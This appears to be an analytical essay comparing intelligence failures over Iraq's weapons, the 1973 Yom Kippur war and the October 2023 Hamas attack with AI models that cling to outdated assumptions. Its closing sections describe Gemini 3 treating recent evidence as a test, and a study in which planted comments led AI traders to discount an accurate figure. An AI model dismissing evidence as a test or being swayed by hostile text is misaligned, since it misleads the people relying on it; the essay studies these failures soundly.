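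Analysts made this error because they assumed that the Iraqi leader, Saddam Hussein, still had the weapons and was hiding them. They had good reasons to think so from past experience. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that its nuclear weapons programme had been much more advanced than US agencies had estimated. In 1995 Iraq admitted to a larger biological programme than it had declared. Analysts learned from these discoveries that a lack of evidence could mean successful concealment, and that they had been too relaxed the last time.

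The United Nations withdrew its inspectors from Iraq in December 1998, and after that US agencies had little good information from inside the country. They relied instead on beliefs from the 1990s. The WMD Commission lists poor collection as a principal cause of the failure, along with serious errors in analysis and not making clear how much of the analysis depended on assumptions. A reader of the estimate could therefore mistake an inference from Iraq's past conduct for knowledge of its current weapons.

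The underestimate of 1991 was a legitimate reason to raise the probability of hidden weapons, but it was evidence only about Iraq in 1991. Iraq secretly destroyed most of its remaining stocks that year, and a decade of inspections, sanctions and air strikes followed. Analysts had corrected for their earlier underestimate just as Iraq's stocks shrank. Wirtz argues that they never assessed how well US policy towards Iraq was working, and calls it ironic that the war came about partly because Washington did not recognise that its policy had succeeded. Analysts had also left the effects of US policy out of their analysis of Iran.

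Saddam's behaviour seemed to confirm the assumption. He obstructed the inspectors even though it did him great political harm, and Wirtz explains that analysts thought no rational ruler would do this unless he had something to hide. Once they accepted this, they did not seriously consider contrary evidence. But a ruler without weapons might also obstruct inspectors to keep a hostile neighbour guessing or to protect his security from foreign spies.

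Suppose a ruler with hidden weapons has a 90% chance of adopting a policy of obstruction, and a ruler without them has a 60% chance. The obstruction has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and ten incidents that follow from the same policy add almost nothing to that. An analyst who treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence would get a ratio of about 58 (1.5 to the tenth power), enough to turn even odds into a probability of 98%.

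Some scholars put more of the blame on politicians. Rovner (2012) attributes the flawed estimates to a complete collapse in relations between the agencies and policymakers, and argues that pressure before the war changed how the agencies treated worst-case scenarios. But Robert Jervis, who also reviewed this failure for the government, argues in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011) that political pressure does not explain the estimates. Wirtz, who worked with him on that review, found no evidence of it either, and points out that the agencies fought off pressure to link Saddam with al-Qaeda.

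That shows that analysts could resist pressure when they disagreed with the administration. It is weaker evidence about their judgments on the weapons, because they already agreed with the administration there and any pressure would have been hard to detect. The post-mortem on Iran had a similar difficulty. Devlin and Jervis found no sign that analysts had distorted their judgments to suit US policy, but could not rule out that the policy had made the Shah's weakness slightly harder to see.

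Jervis also thinks that analysts made significant errors on both Iran and Iraq, but that without those errors they would have been less certain, not reached fundamentally different conclusions. At several points, their inferences fit the available information better than the truth did. If he is right, the avoidable error on Iraq was mostly overconfidence, and even a careful analyst in 2002 would probably have thought that Saddam had some weapons of mass destruction.

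### Breaks with precedent

In 1983 the CIA's Senior Review Panel studied a set of failed estimates for the agency's director. Its members were not working analysts; the CIA's *Senior Review Panel Review of Estimates* (1984) mentions an ambassador, a retired general, a former assistant secretary of state and a scientist. The panel concluded that the failures all involved a break with the past that looked unlikely at first, so precedent helped little or even misled. It also criticised the habit of forecasting a single outcome, which left readers with no description of what actually happened.

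The agency used the panel's study in a six-day course for analysts. The course outline, in the CIA's *Intelligence Successes and Failures* (1984), identifies military threats, third-world revolutions and sharp policy changes as the events the agency had most often failed to anticipate. Students worked through Cuba, Iran and the 1973 Middle East war, which also surprised Israel. The outline lists a bias towards expecting trends to continue and towards confirming evidence among the barriers to good analysis. Iraq fits the pattern less obviously because the change there was the disappearance of weapons, and a country that gives up its weapons in secret produces much less news than one that imports them.

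The course also used Cuba to teach a "paradox of risk", in which the more outrageous a move is, the less anyone expects it and the safer it is for the side that makes it. An opponent can choose an action partly because analysts consider it improbable, so precedent is a poorer guide to deliberate surprises than to most other events. The paradox does not apply to Iran, where nobody planned the revolution around the CIA's expectations. Devlin and Jervis found that analysts had little information about the opposition, and what they had was hard to interpret even without deception.

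### Hindsight and the selection of failures

Governments order post-mortems mainly after failures, so post-mortems cannot show how often reliance on precedent fails. Kent wrote that formal estimates based on the same reasoning about what a well-informed government would normally do had been right in hundreds of cases. His office produced 50 to 80 estimates a year, or 500 to 800 in a decade. *Dateline Langley* counts at least 30 alleged intelligence failures that Congress or the press investigated from 1960 onwards. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many alleged failures did not involve a formal estimate, but they suggest that the famous cases are a small part of the record.

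Suppose analysts predict 1,000 times that an existing pattern will continue, and they are wrong 30 times. A reviewer who studies only the 30 failures will find that the analysts relied on precedent in every one, and may conclude that relying on precedent is a bad method, even though it gave the right answer 97% of the time.

Suppose a second group of analysts is quicker to predict change. They correctly warn of 10 of the 30 breaks but also give 90 false alarms. With the 20 breaks they miss, they make 110 errors, compared with the first group's 30. Their approach is still better if missing a break does more than nine times as much harm as a false alarm. Post-mortems on missed warnings leave out the false alarms, so they cannot establish whether missing a break is that much more harmful.

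Devlin and Jervis saw this problem in 1979. To find out whether CIA analysts really were too complacent overall, they asked for reviews of successes and of false alarms, including cases where the CIA had expected a government to fall and it survived. They also credited the analysts on Iran with not letting the country's communist party distract them and with correctly judging that the army would stay loyal until very late. The later false alarm over Iraq helped to bring about a war, so false alarms are not always the less harmful kind of error.

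Knowing the outcome also distorts reviews. A reviewer reads the reports in a sensible order and knows which ones matter, whereas the analyst received them in fragments, often late and with a deadline to meet. Eight reports about missiles look alarming on their own, but much less so among a thousand others. Jervis adds that critics often infer from a wrong answer that the method must have been bad. According to a CIA chapter on hindsight (1999), analysts overestimate the quality of their own past judgments, while other people underestimate it. Both errors come more from how memory and judgment work than from self-interest.

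A full count of right and wrong judgments would help, but the agencies found it hard to produce one. Abbot Smith reports in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* that he tried to calculate a batting average for the estimates and found it impossible. Kent's office began doing post-mortems in the early 1950s to find gaps in its knowledge, but Kent complained that they became "a major pain in the neck", as quoted in Marchio's *How good is your batting average?*

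Researchers have since had more success with smaller sets of forecasts. *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* describes a way to score vaguely worded forecasts and applies it to ten published products, including the main judgments of two declassified national estimates. The forecasts were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the wording implied. But analysts can be well calibrated across many routine questions and still fail seriously on a rare one. If they give each of 100 possible upheavals a 5% chance and five happen, they are perfectly calibrated, but their government has still been surprised five times.

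## Israeli warning failures in 1973 and 2023

Israelis call a fixed conception a *konzepzia*. The word is now an insult, and it is best known from the war that began on 6 October 1973, when Egypt and Syria launched a joint surprise attack on Israel on Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. Israel won the war but lost more than 2,600 soldiers. Its intelligence officers studied the failure for the next fifty years, but on 7 October 2023 Hamas, the Islamist movement that ruled the Gaza Strip, surprised Israel again and killed about 1,200 people.

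### The conception of 1973

In the Six-Day War of 1967, Israel took the Sinai Peninsula from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria. Israeli military intelligence, which produced the national estimates, assumed that both countries wanted the land back but would wait until they were ready. Under its conception, Egypt would not go to war until it had strike aircraft or surface-to-surface missiles that could hit targets deep inside Israel, because without them the Israeli air force could bomb Cairo at will, and Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Analysts did not expect Egypt to receive new aircraft before 1974 or 1975, so they thought war in 1973 unlikely on both fronts.

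The Egyptian half of the conception came from an excellent source, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president Nasser. Marwan had taken it from Egyptian discussions and documents, the Israeli columnist Amir Oren explains in *Was Groupthink Responsible for Israel's Surprise in the 1973 War* (2023). Israeli analysts thought they only had to compare it with the weapons Egypt received.

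But in 1972 President Anwar Sadat changed the Egyptian plan and decided on a limited war with the weapons he already had. His army would cross the Suez Canal, hold a strip of Sinai protected by its anti-aircraft missiles, and leave the superpowers to force both sides to negotiate. Only the old plan required the aircraft Egypt lacked. According to Brookings' *The fog of certainty* (2017), Israelis judged victory in purely military terms, while Sadat would accept losses on the battlefield to win at the negotiating table. Zvi Zamir, the director of Mossad, the foreign intelligence service, later said that he had passed on information about the new strategy. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it.

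Even slight doubt about Sadat's aims would have changed the estimate a lot. Suppose analysts had given a 20% chance that he had settled for a limited war, and a 50% chance that, if so, he would start it that autumn. Their estimate of the probability of war would then have been at least 10%, no matter how few aircraft Egypt had.

A false alarm made such doubt less likely. In April 1973 several sources, including Marwan, warned that Egypt would attack in May. Zeira thought war improbable, but the army's chief of staff, David Elazar, raised its readiness, which cost tens of millions of Israeli pounds. No attack came. Accounts differ on whether Sadat postponed a real attack or only staged the preparations.

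The episode strengthened Zeira's reputation and made another costly alert harder to justify. But the quiet spring was weak evidence for the conception. Suppose the chance of war that spring was 1% if the conception was true and 30% if it was out of date. Peace was then only 1.4 times as likely under the conception, and an analyst who began 80% sure of it should have ended about 85% sure. Because wars are rare, a mistaken theory that predicts peace will usually seem right.

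### The last eleven days

Warnings came from several kinds of source in the days before the attack, and military intelligence had an answer to nearly all of them.

| Date in 1973 | Warning | Explanation or response |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan told Prime Minister Golda Meir that Syrian forces were in position to attack | Syria feared an Israeli attack and would not fight without Egypt |
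| 1 and 3 October | Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov of Southern Command wrote that Egypt was preparing for war | His superior accepted the official view that the Egyptians were holding an exercise, and the papers did not reach headquarters |
| Early October | Naval intelligence concluded that Egypt's fleet was preparing for war | Headquarters took the activity for part of the exercise |
| Night of 4–5 October | Intercepted messages showed Soviet advisers' families leaving Syria | Zeira had no clear explanation but kept his estimate |
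| 5 October | Photographs and observers showed a huge Egyptian deployment along the canal | Analysts listed the signs of attack and still rated the probability of war as low |
| Night of 5–6 October | Marwan told Zamir in London that war would begin the next day | The government mobilised reserves; the heads of military intelligence were still unsure |

The exercise was an effective cover because it explained most of what observers could see on the Egyptian side. Troop movements, bridging equipment and busy radio networks would look much the same before an exercise or an attack. The Soviet evacuation was better evidence of an attack, since an exercise gave advisers' families no reason to leave. Zeira later testified that the evacuation had troubled him, but it did not lead him to give up the conception.

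He also had a plan for finding out whether his analysts were wrong. Israel had hidden battery-powered listening devices in Egypt, and Zeira told the postwar commission of inquiry that these were his insurance. The plan was sensible because it specified in advance what evidence would overturn the conception. But according to several historians and former officers, he refused to switch the devices on until shortly before the war, for fear of losing them, and then ran them for only a few hours. Zeira disputes this. Israel's leaders took the lack of alarming intercepts as reassurance, although devices that are switched off produce no intercepts whether or not an attack is coming.

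### The Agranat Commission and cognitive closure

Meir's government set up a commission of inquiry in November 1973 under Shimon Agranat, the chief justice. Jewish Virtual Library's *The Agranat Commission* records that the commission heard 58 witnesses over 140 sessions. Its interim report of 1 April 1974 found that the conception had led to complacency and caused analysts to ignore evidence. It recommended dismissing Zeira, his deputy, the head of the Egyptian department, the general in charge of Southern Command and that command's intelligence officer. It also held Elazar responsible, and he resigned. The commission did not judge whether the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, was responsible, which it considered outside its remit.

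The commission also objected to military intelligence's monopoly on national estimates. The Foreign Ministry and Mossad then built up their own research departments, and military intelligence created a devil's advocate unit to argue against its own conclusions.

In an early academic study, *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Avi Shlaim (1976) agrees that the problem was mostly interpretation. He notes that Israel had ample and accurate information on Arab military moves but misread their purpose. He explains the error through both psychology and organisation, and doubts that any reform could eliminate surprise.

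Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski (2003), in *Intelligence Failure and Need for Cognitive Closure*, offer a more specific psychological explanation. The need for cognitive closure is a desire for a firm answer rather than continued uncertainty. A person with a strong need tends to settle on an answer early and then "freeze" on it. Using newly available evidence, Bar-Joseph and Kruglanski argue that several leading figures in Israeli intelligence had a strong need for closure and froze on the accepted view that an attack was unlikely, so further warnings had little effect on them.

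Some of the record fits this account. At least seven intelligence officials disagreed with the low estimate before the war, including Zamir and the heads of intelligence for the navy and Northern Command, but none managed to change it. Colleagues described Zeira as authoritarian and decisive. He tended to avoid conflicting assessments, unlike his predecessor, Aharon Yariv.

But the explanation is hard to test. Psychologists usually measure the need for closure with a questionnaire that did not exist until two decades after the war, so researchers have to infer it from how the officers behaved, and much of that behaviour is the failure the trait is supposed to explain. Better evidence would come from Zeira's earlier decisions unrelated to Egypt, or from a comparison with equally stubborn officers whose estimates turned out right. Marwan's reports also explain much better why analysts held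 this particular view, since a need for closure would explain only why they kept it.

### Other explanations for 1973

Oren rejects the idea that a conception in military intelligence caused the disaster. He argues that any government must work from assumptions, and that analysts debated theirs and tried to keep them up to date. One of their mistakes was factual. They argued over whether Egypt had usable Scud missiles and decided that it probably did not, but the Scuds had been in the country since early summer 1973. If Oren is right about the Scuds, Egypt had already met one of the conception's conditions, and an analyst who fully believed the conception should have become more worried.

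Oren also argues that leaders had stopped relying on the estimate. About 36 hours before the attack, Dayan and Elazar, and later Meir, began to work on the assumption that war might be coming. They asked the United States to help calm the situation and put the standing army on full alert, but they did not call up the reserves because they believed the regular troops could block an invasion by themselves. Oren considers this belief the real *konzepzia*, one that the politicians shared. In *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (2022), he adds that they thought acting on the warnings would be worse than waiting, especially three weeks before an election.

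A simple decision rule shows why this belief mattered so much. If leaders think an attack on an unprepared front would do five times as much harm as an unnecessary mobilisation, they should mobilise once the probability of war passes 20%. If they think it would do 100 times as much harm, the threshold falls to 1%. With a realistic view of the harm a surprise attack would do, Meir's government could have called up the reserves even while accepting that war was improbable.

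But Oren goes too far in calling the intelligence estimate a minor matter. The government mobilised within hours of hearing from Marwan that war would start that day. Its opinion of the regular army had not changed overnight, so the higher probability of war must have prompted it to act. Confidence in the army and the belief that war was unlikely supported each other, because a low probability of attack made it seem unnecessary to ask how well the front would hold.

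Oren's criticism of the commission is more convincing. The commission's terms of reference covered the approach to the war and the first three days of fighting, and it left out Meir's diplomacy. Sadat had openly threatened war and sent messages through visitors, while Meir refused to promise an eventual full withdrawal from Sinai. Yigael Yadin, one of the commission's two retired generals, had asked Meir's confidants about a cabinet post hours before he agreed to serve. The commission thought voters should judge the politicians, but it reported three months after the election.

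Deception and poor collection also contributed. According to Oren, the Egyptian and Syrian general staffs confirmed the date only on 3 October, and Sadat and Syria's president, Hafiz al-Assad, kept it from the officer whose information reached Hussein. Israel had no source close to Assad comparable to Marwan. Zeira and his deputy blamed the collection agencies for not giving them the most relevant information. That excuse is weak for the final two days, when they knew about the evacuation, had the photographs and then received Marwan's warning.

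The army's organisation made the evidence look weaker than it was. Siman-Tov's superior did not pass on his papers. Northern Command's intelligence officer disagreed with headquarters about Syria, but nobody told him about Hussein's warning, which would have supported him. Elazar said afterwards that he would have mobilised earlier if he had received more of the information. A fixed conception may also have contributed, because officers who already believe that war is unlikely have less reason to pass on a lieutenant's doubts.

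### Hamas and the Jericho Wall plan

In 2023 Israeli officials believed that they had deterred Hamas. The Israeli military published the main findings of its own inquiries in February 2025, and Yoav Zitun summarises them in the Ynet article *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*. Zitun reports that officials thought Hamas neither wanted a large war nor was preparing for one, and that it would not start one without Israel noticing. Ceasefire agreements seemed to confirm this. The inquiries found that Hamas had been preparing since 2016, and that the fighting in Gaza in 2021 had made it more confident that it could defeat Israel.

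Israeli intelligence had already obtained the attack plan, which it called "Jericho Wall". DW reports that Hamas began discussing a large attack after the 2014 Gaza war and that Yahya Sinwar, its leader in Gaza from 2017, did most to develop the plan. Hamas would overrun the army's Gaza Division and take hostages. According to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, Israel found a general version in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it showed what forces Hamas wanted to build, not what Hamas was about to do. Some who read the 2022 version did not know about the earlier one, so they could not see that Hamas had been working on the idea for years.

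The plan then had little effect on Israeli defences. The army's Operations Directorate discussed it only twice in 2022. That November, a Southern Command document of about 60 pages gave one page to a possible large above-ground attack, which it called a "raid". Herzi Halevi, who became chief of staff in January 2023, first heard of the plan after the war began.

Two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers in military intelligence argued that Hamas could carry out the plan. The US research institute IDA quotes an email in which one of them, known as Sergeant V, pointed out that Hamas had practised the plan: "It is no longer a plan only on paper". Practice is better evidence than a document, since an army may write plans it never intends to use. But the training also fitted the prevailing view that Hamas was building up its forces for a later date.

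The attack was far larger than the defence had planned for. Zitun gives Southern Command's worst case as about 70 attackers crossing at two places, while Ynetnews gives it as several dozen at six to eight places. The military counted some 5,500 people crossing through 114 breaches in the fence, according to JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct. 7 failures*.

### The night before the attack

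Military intelligence and Southern Command received at least five warning signs on the evening and night of 6 October 2023. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers found an explanation for each, usually that something similar had happened before. They also thought that Hamas was nervous and that its unusual activity could be defensive, because leaks from an Israeli cabinet meeting the previous week had suggested that Israel might assassinate Hamas's leaders.

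The best-documented sign was the activation of Israeli SIM cards in Gaza, which attackers would need for their phones to work inside Israel. The Shin Bet, Israel's internal security service, found that 45 were activated between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack, according to Michigan Public (2025). Its officers discounted them because a similar number had been activated at the same time the year before. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) instead reports that far more were activated than in the past, and Halevi, quoted in The National's *Intelligence experts discuss bitter aftermath of Israel's October 7 inquiry* (2025), also said that earlier activations were smaller in scale.

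How reasonable the officers were depends on which account is correct. If the same number of cards were activated every autumn, the activations were weak evidence of an attack, but if far more were activated this time, the earlier cases were a poor guide.

Even a close match with the year before might have been misleading. Zitun reports that Hamas first planned to attack during the Jewish holidays in autumn 2022, then postponed. The SIM cards switched on that autumn could therefore have been part of preparations for a real attack, which officers later remembered as a harmless exercise. This is conjecture, and Ynetnews places the earlier near-attacks in the spring of 2022 and 2023. But any service that treats each postponed attack as a false alarm will learn to ignore the signs of a real one, which may also have happened in May 1973.

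Yaron Finkelman, the head of Southern Command, had foreseen this kind of error. At a meeting in July 2022, he concluded that Hamas could achieve surprise only if it passed off its preparations as a drill or if Israel mistook them for a reaction to an Israeli threat. In a telephone assessment at about 3 a.m. on 7 October, he gave the same two explanations for what Hamas was doing.

At 3:03 a.m. the Shin Bet told other agencies that the signs might point to an offensive, and it also sent a small team south. Finkelman and Halevi did not raise the readiness of the 671 soldiers on duty with the Gaza Division, partly because visible preparations might show Hamas that Israel was monitoring it. The attack began at 6:29 a.m.

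The signs would not have justified certainty. Suppose the chance of a major attack on any given night was 1 in 1,000, and each of the five signs was twice as likely before an attack as on another night. If the signs were independent, together they would have raised the probability to about 3%. It would have been lower if a single cause, such as fear of assassination, could have produced all five. But waking soldiers is a much smaller step than mobilising a country's reserves, so even a 1% or 2% chance could have been enough to justify it. The military inquiry concluded that the army could have improved its readiness without exposing its sources.

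### The inquiries and their disagreements

The inquiries of February 2025 described the surprise as total and worse than in 1973. One found that nobody, even at the lowest level, had detected any sign of the attack in advance. That finding is hard to reconcile with the five signs that night, or with the ten or more that the inquiries counted over the previous two years. It probably means that people had the information but did not recognise it as a warning.

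A later committee of experts, led by the retired general Sami Turgeman, reviewed the military's investigations. All Israel News reports that the committee faulted them for leaving out Jericho Wall and the army's organisational culture. Israel National News lists the committee's six causes, starting with a false perception of the threat from Hamas. Units had collected high-quality information that could have led to an alert, so the committee rejected a lack of intelligence as the cause of the surprise.

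Collection still had one important gap. Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had for years concentrated on senior Hamas leaders and deliberately did not follow lower-ranking commanders, so it missed the briefings that spread from dozens of fighters to thousands over the last day before the attack. The belief about Hamas may have contributed to this choice, since analysts who think a war depends on a few cautious leaders will want to listen mainly to those leaders.

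Another retired general, Roni Numa, is investigating how the military handled Jericho Wall. His mandate does not cover politicians. Israel National News' *October 7th massacre* (2026) reports remarks he made in July 2026, while the inquiry was still under way. He said that the army had "failed to realize that we did not understand Hamas". He was also shocked that some units had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture.

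Individual blame is also disputed. The Gaza Division's intelligence officer is considered to have firmly rejected the possibility that Hamas would carry out the plan, according to The Jerusalem Post's *High Court clears publication of identity of Gaza Division intelligence officer*. Israel National News' *Gaza intelligence officer's explosive defense revealed* (2026) reports that he has filed objections to the army's decision to hold him personally responsible.

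No independent state commission has yet examined the 2023 failure. Benjamin Netanyahu, prime minister during the attack, opposed one and wanted politicians to choose the members of any inquiry. Ettinger (2026), in *Oct. 7 political inquiry bill passes first reading as opposition boycotts*, describes a bill from Netanyahu's coalition for a six-member committee, which passed its first reading in July. After the October election, a bill for a state commission passed a preliminary vote by 65 to 50 on 25 November. The Straits Times' *Israeli lawmakers advance Bill for Oct 7 attack commission inquiry* (2026) reports that the bill needs three more readings. The commission would have five members and have to publish an interim report within a year.

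The scope of any inquiry into the October 7 attack matters because policy and intelligence were hard to separate. Israel had chosen to contain Hamas rather than defeat it, and had let Qatari money into Gaza. Three months before the attack, Netanyahu told the military to concentrate on Iran, Hezbollah and the West Bank. Ynetnews also reports that he learned of the attack plan in 2018. i24NEWS's *Eisenkot advances October 7 state inquiry bill amid unity government talks* (2026) reports that the proposed commission would examine Netanyahu's role. Al Majalla's *The fight over Israel's October 7 inquiry* (2026) predicts that any panel will fault more officers than ministers, as the Agranat Commission did.

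### Why studying 1973 did not prevent 2023

The Center for Israel Education (2025) notes that three of the 2025 findings also appear in the Agranat report: officials underestimated the enemy, missed warnings and were unprepared. All three would be true of almost any successful surprise attack, so the overlap does not prove that Israel made the same mistake twice or that it learned nothing in between.

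One explanation for the 2023 failure is that military intelligence had learned to watch for another 1973. Amos Yadlin, a former head of the service, said in 2013 that the trauma had left it too focused on warning of war. For decades that mainly meant war with the armies of neighbouring states. Officials regarded Hamas as a secondary threat and worried most about its roughly 15,000 rockets. A force that crosses a fence on foot and in pickup trucks also needs far less visible preparation than an army crossing a canal.

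The general lesson, to question assumptions, was also hard to apply. The February inquiries found no systematic effort to challenge the belief about Hamas. In the weeks before the attack, however, Southern Command had set up "red teams" to argue against accepted views and had asked them, among other things, whether Israel had really deterred Hamas. At the end of September 2023 they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Sinwar was pragmatic and did not want to escalate. The test came late and was incomplete, with further conclusions due in November, but it shows that a mistaken belief can survive a deliberate challenge if the challengers find the same evidence persuasive.

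Hamas had helped to supply that evidence through a deception that, the Israeli military concluded, had lasted for years. An enemy that knows what analysts believe can act as they expect until the last moment. Sadat had a similar advantage in 1973. In both cases, analysts became more confident the more closely they followed the other side's apparent restraint.

Israel also trusted its defences to limit the damage if warning failed. In 1973 leaders relied on the regular army, and in 2023 on an expensive barrier above and below ground, which led them to keep fewer troops at the border. Better estimates would not have corrected this reliance. A commander could have found the weakness just by asking what would happen if the estimate were wrong, without predicting what Hamas would do.

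## How far the comparison between analysts and AI models holds

Israeli officers in 1973 and Google's Gemini 3 in 2025 both had good evidence that the world had changed, and both explained it away. The two cases are closely alike in only some respects.

| Point of comparison | Intelligence analysts | AI models | Likeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the assumption | An opponent's or ally's past behaviour, sometimes with secret reports | Patterns in the training text | Close |
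| Treatment of contrary evidence | Analysts took it for an exercise, a bluff or concealment | Some models took it for forgery, satire or a test | Close, if the model has the evidence |
| Knowledge of the assumption's age | Analysts can look up the date of a report, but may not do so | Facts in the weights carry no date, and models often misstate their own cutoff | Partial |
| Pressures that sustain it | Careers, reputations, the cost of false alarms | Habits from training, such as agreeing with users | Weak |
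| Role of an adversary | Opponents learn the assumption and plan around it | Opponents rarely cause it but could exploit it | Partial |
| Speed of correction | Slow, but the lesson can last | Sometimes immediate, but limited to one conversation | Weak |

### Precedent and doubts about sources

Assumptions that rest on precedent are usually right, which makes them hard to give up. In *The Limits of Prediction*, Bobby W. (2019) observes that analysts forecast well when the future continues the past, and that this success makes them falsely confident that it will continue. The review panel that studied failed US estimates in 1983 called the resulting error a "prejudice toward continuity".

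Language models have a similar bias, with an extra cause. A model may favour a former officeholder just because more pages in its training data name that person. An analyst can accept a succession after one reliable report, without having to see the new name as often as the old one.

Relying on precedent does the most harm when current evidence is missing. US analysts fell back on beliefs from the 1990s after inspectors left Iraq, and ChatGPT fell back on text from 2024 when it denied Maduro's capture. But the analysts knew the inspectors had left, while ChatGPT's reply gave no sign that it was missing fifteen months of news. Most analysts in the famous failures also had new reports, which they misread. A model without search gets no new reports, so ChatGPT was more like an analyst who answers a question after reading nothing for over a year. Gemini 3 is a closer match for the intelligence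 failures because it had recent articles in its context.

The comparison is closest where doubt about the source protected the assumption. Analysts who expected Iraq to hide its weapons could treat a failed search as a sign of good concealment. Once Gemini's reasoning treated its surroundings as a test, it also treated a page dated 2026 as part of the test. In both cases, the belief could account for the evidence that should have counted against it, so more evidence of the same kind changed almost nothing. The analysts had better grounds for their doubt, since Iraq had deceived inspectors. Nobody was deceiving Gemini about the date, although models probably encounter many invented scenarios in training.

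### Careers, corrections and adversaries

An analyst can find out how old an assumption is. Israeli analysts could have asked how old Marwan's information about Egypt's plans was and whether Sadat had changed those plans since. A model has no file in which to look up the age of its assumptions, and it may be wrong even about its own training cutoff.

Analysts also have jobs and security clearances to lose. *What They Want to Hear* (Curlee, 2026) argues that firings and revoked clearances are teaching US intelligence officers to keep quiet. In May 2025 the US government removed the heads of the National Intelligence Council after a dispute over an assessment of a Venezuelan gang. Officials said they were ending the politicisation of intelligence, while critics said the government had removed the council's leaders for refusing a political request.

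Unlike an analyst, a model has no career that admitting an error could damage. Gemini 3 apologised to Karpathy once a search had confirmed the year. Training can still produce habits with effects similar to those of career pressure, such as keeping to an answer more firmly after stating it. The people who pass on a model's answers do have careers, and they may quote the model only when it supports what their superiors already think.

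Gemini's correction applied only to Karpathy's conversation. The weights stayed the same, so the next user could encounter the same disbelief. Some products carry notes from one conversation to the next, but usually for a single user. To correct every copy, the developer has to release a new model, which takes months. Analysts are slower to persuade, but they remember the lesson and can teach it to colleagues. They can also overcorrect, as they did on Iraq after 1991.

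Adversaries usually contribute more to an analyst's error than to a model's. A Hoover Institution paper on strategic surprise calls deception the easiest way to achieve it, and gives the example of Russia passing off its preparations to invade Ukraine in 2022 as exercises. The events that make a model's knowledge outdated, such as the fall of a government, are not staged to deceive the model. But an opponent who wanted to exploit a model's assumptions would have an advantage that Sadat and Hamas lacked, because anyone can pay for access to a commercial model and ask for its predictions.

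An opponent could also plant doubts about an accurate source. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which AI traders saw a share's price and an accurate figure for its true value. The value rose from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. When the traders also read ordinary market commentary, every order they placed pushed the price towards the true value. The researchers then gave them eight comments claiming that the figure was 25% to 30% too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average gap between price and value grew to between five and seven times its baseline. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded towards the true value 42% of the time.

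The comments told the traders to use the lower figure, so some of this effect may be due to obedience rather than doubt. The traders also had no independent way to check the figure. Even so, they could see the accurate figure throughout, and a few hostile comments were enough to make them discount it.

### Errors that different models share

Israel ended military intelligence's monopoly on national estimates after 1973. Separate offices offer less protection against error if they all consult the same AI model. Using different models may not help much, because models from different developers often make the same mistakes.

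*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

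The problem appears in specialised subjects too. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but it was often outvoted. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each right only 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote.

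Shared errors make a second opinion less valuable. Suppose two advisors, who each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time, give the same answer. The probability that they are right is about 99% if their errors are independent, but about 94% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

The same loss applies to averages. If $n$ advisors make errors of similar size with an average correlation of $\rho$, averaging their estimates reduces error only as much as averaging this number of independent advisors would:

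$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Their errors correlated at about 0.65 on measures that limit the effect of outliers, so the 15 models were worth about 1.5 independent ones. Asking the same model again averages out its random variation but doesn't reduce its average error. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classifying software gave about as much information as 1.6 independent ones.

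*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. This figure is probably inflated, because the paper defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome (0 or 1), so every forecaster's error on a question includes the same outcome. If half the events happened, the errors of two forecasters who each tossed their own coin to choose between 40% and 60% would have a correlation of 0.96.

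Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) raise the broader objection in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that models may fail on the same questions simply because those questions are hard. When they allowed for difficulty in the data that Kim and colleagues had used, the excess agreement shrank sharply and sometimes became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models share a blind spot, this method counts the affected questions as hard and hides the blind spot. The researchers could not tell whether difficulty or shared blind spots explained the agreement.

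For an office that wants a second opinion, the immediate result is the same under either explanation, since the second model fails when the first one does. But the remedy depends on the explanation. Another advisor won't help much if a question is hard for everyone, but one person with today's reports can correct fifteen models if the question is hard only for advisors without recent information.

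Models may overlap in their outdated answers even more than in their other errors. If an event happened after two models' cutoffs and neither model searches, neither will have information about it, whichever company built them. A model with a later cutoff might, but in the tests on Vietnam's 2025 reform, most models that had learned about the reform still gave the old provinces when the question had no cue.

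An organisation can reduce the overlap by choosing models that differ. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, tried every permitted way of dividing five forecasts among five models on 113 questions. The best combination used four of the models. Grok 4 ranked third on its own, but leaving it out lowered the score by about 1.7 points on a scale where perfect foresight is 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because the two made similar forecasts. These differences are small, and the researchers gave no margins of error.

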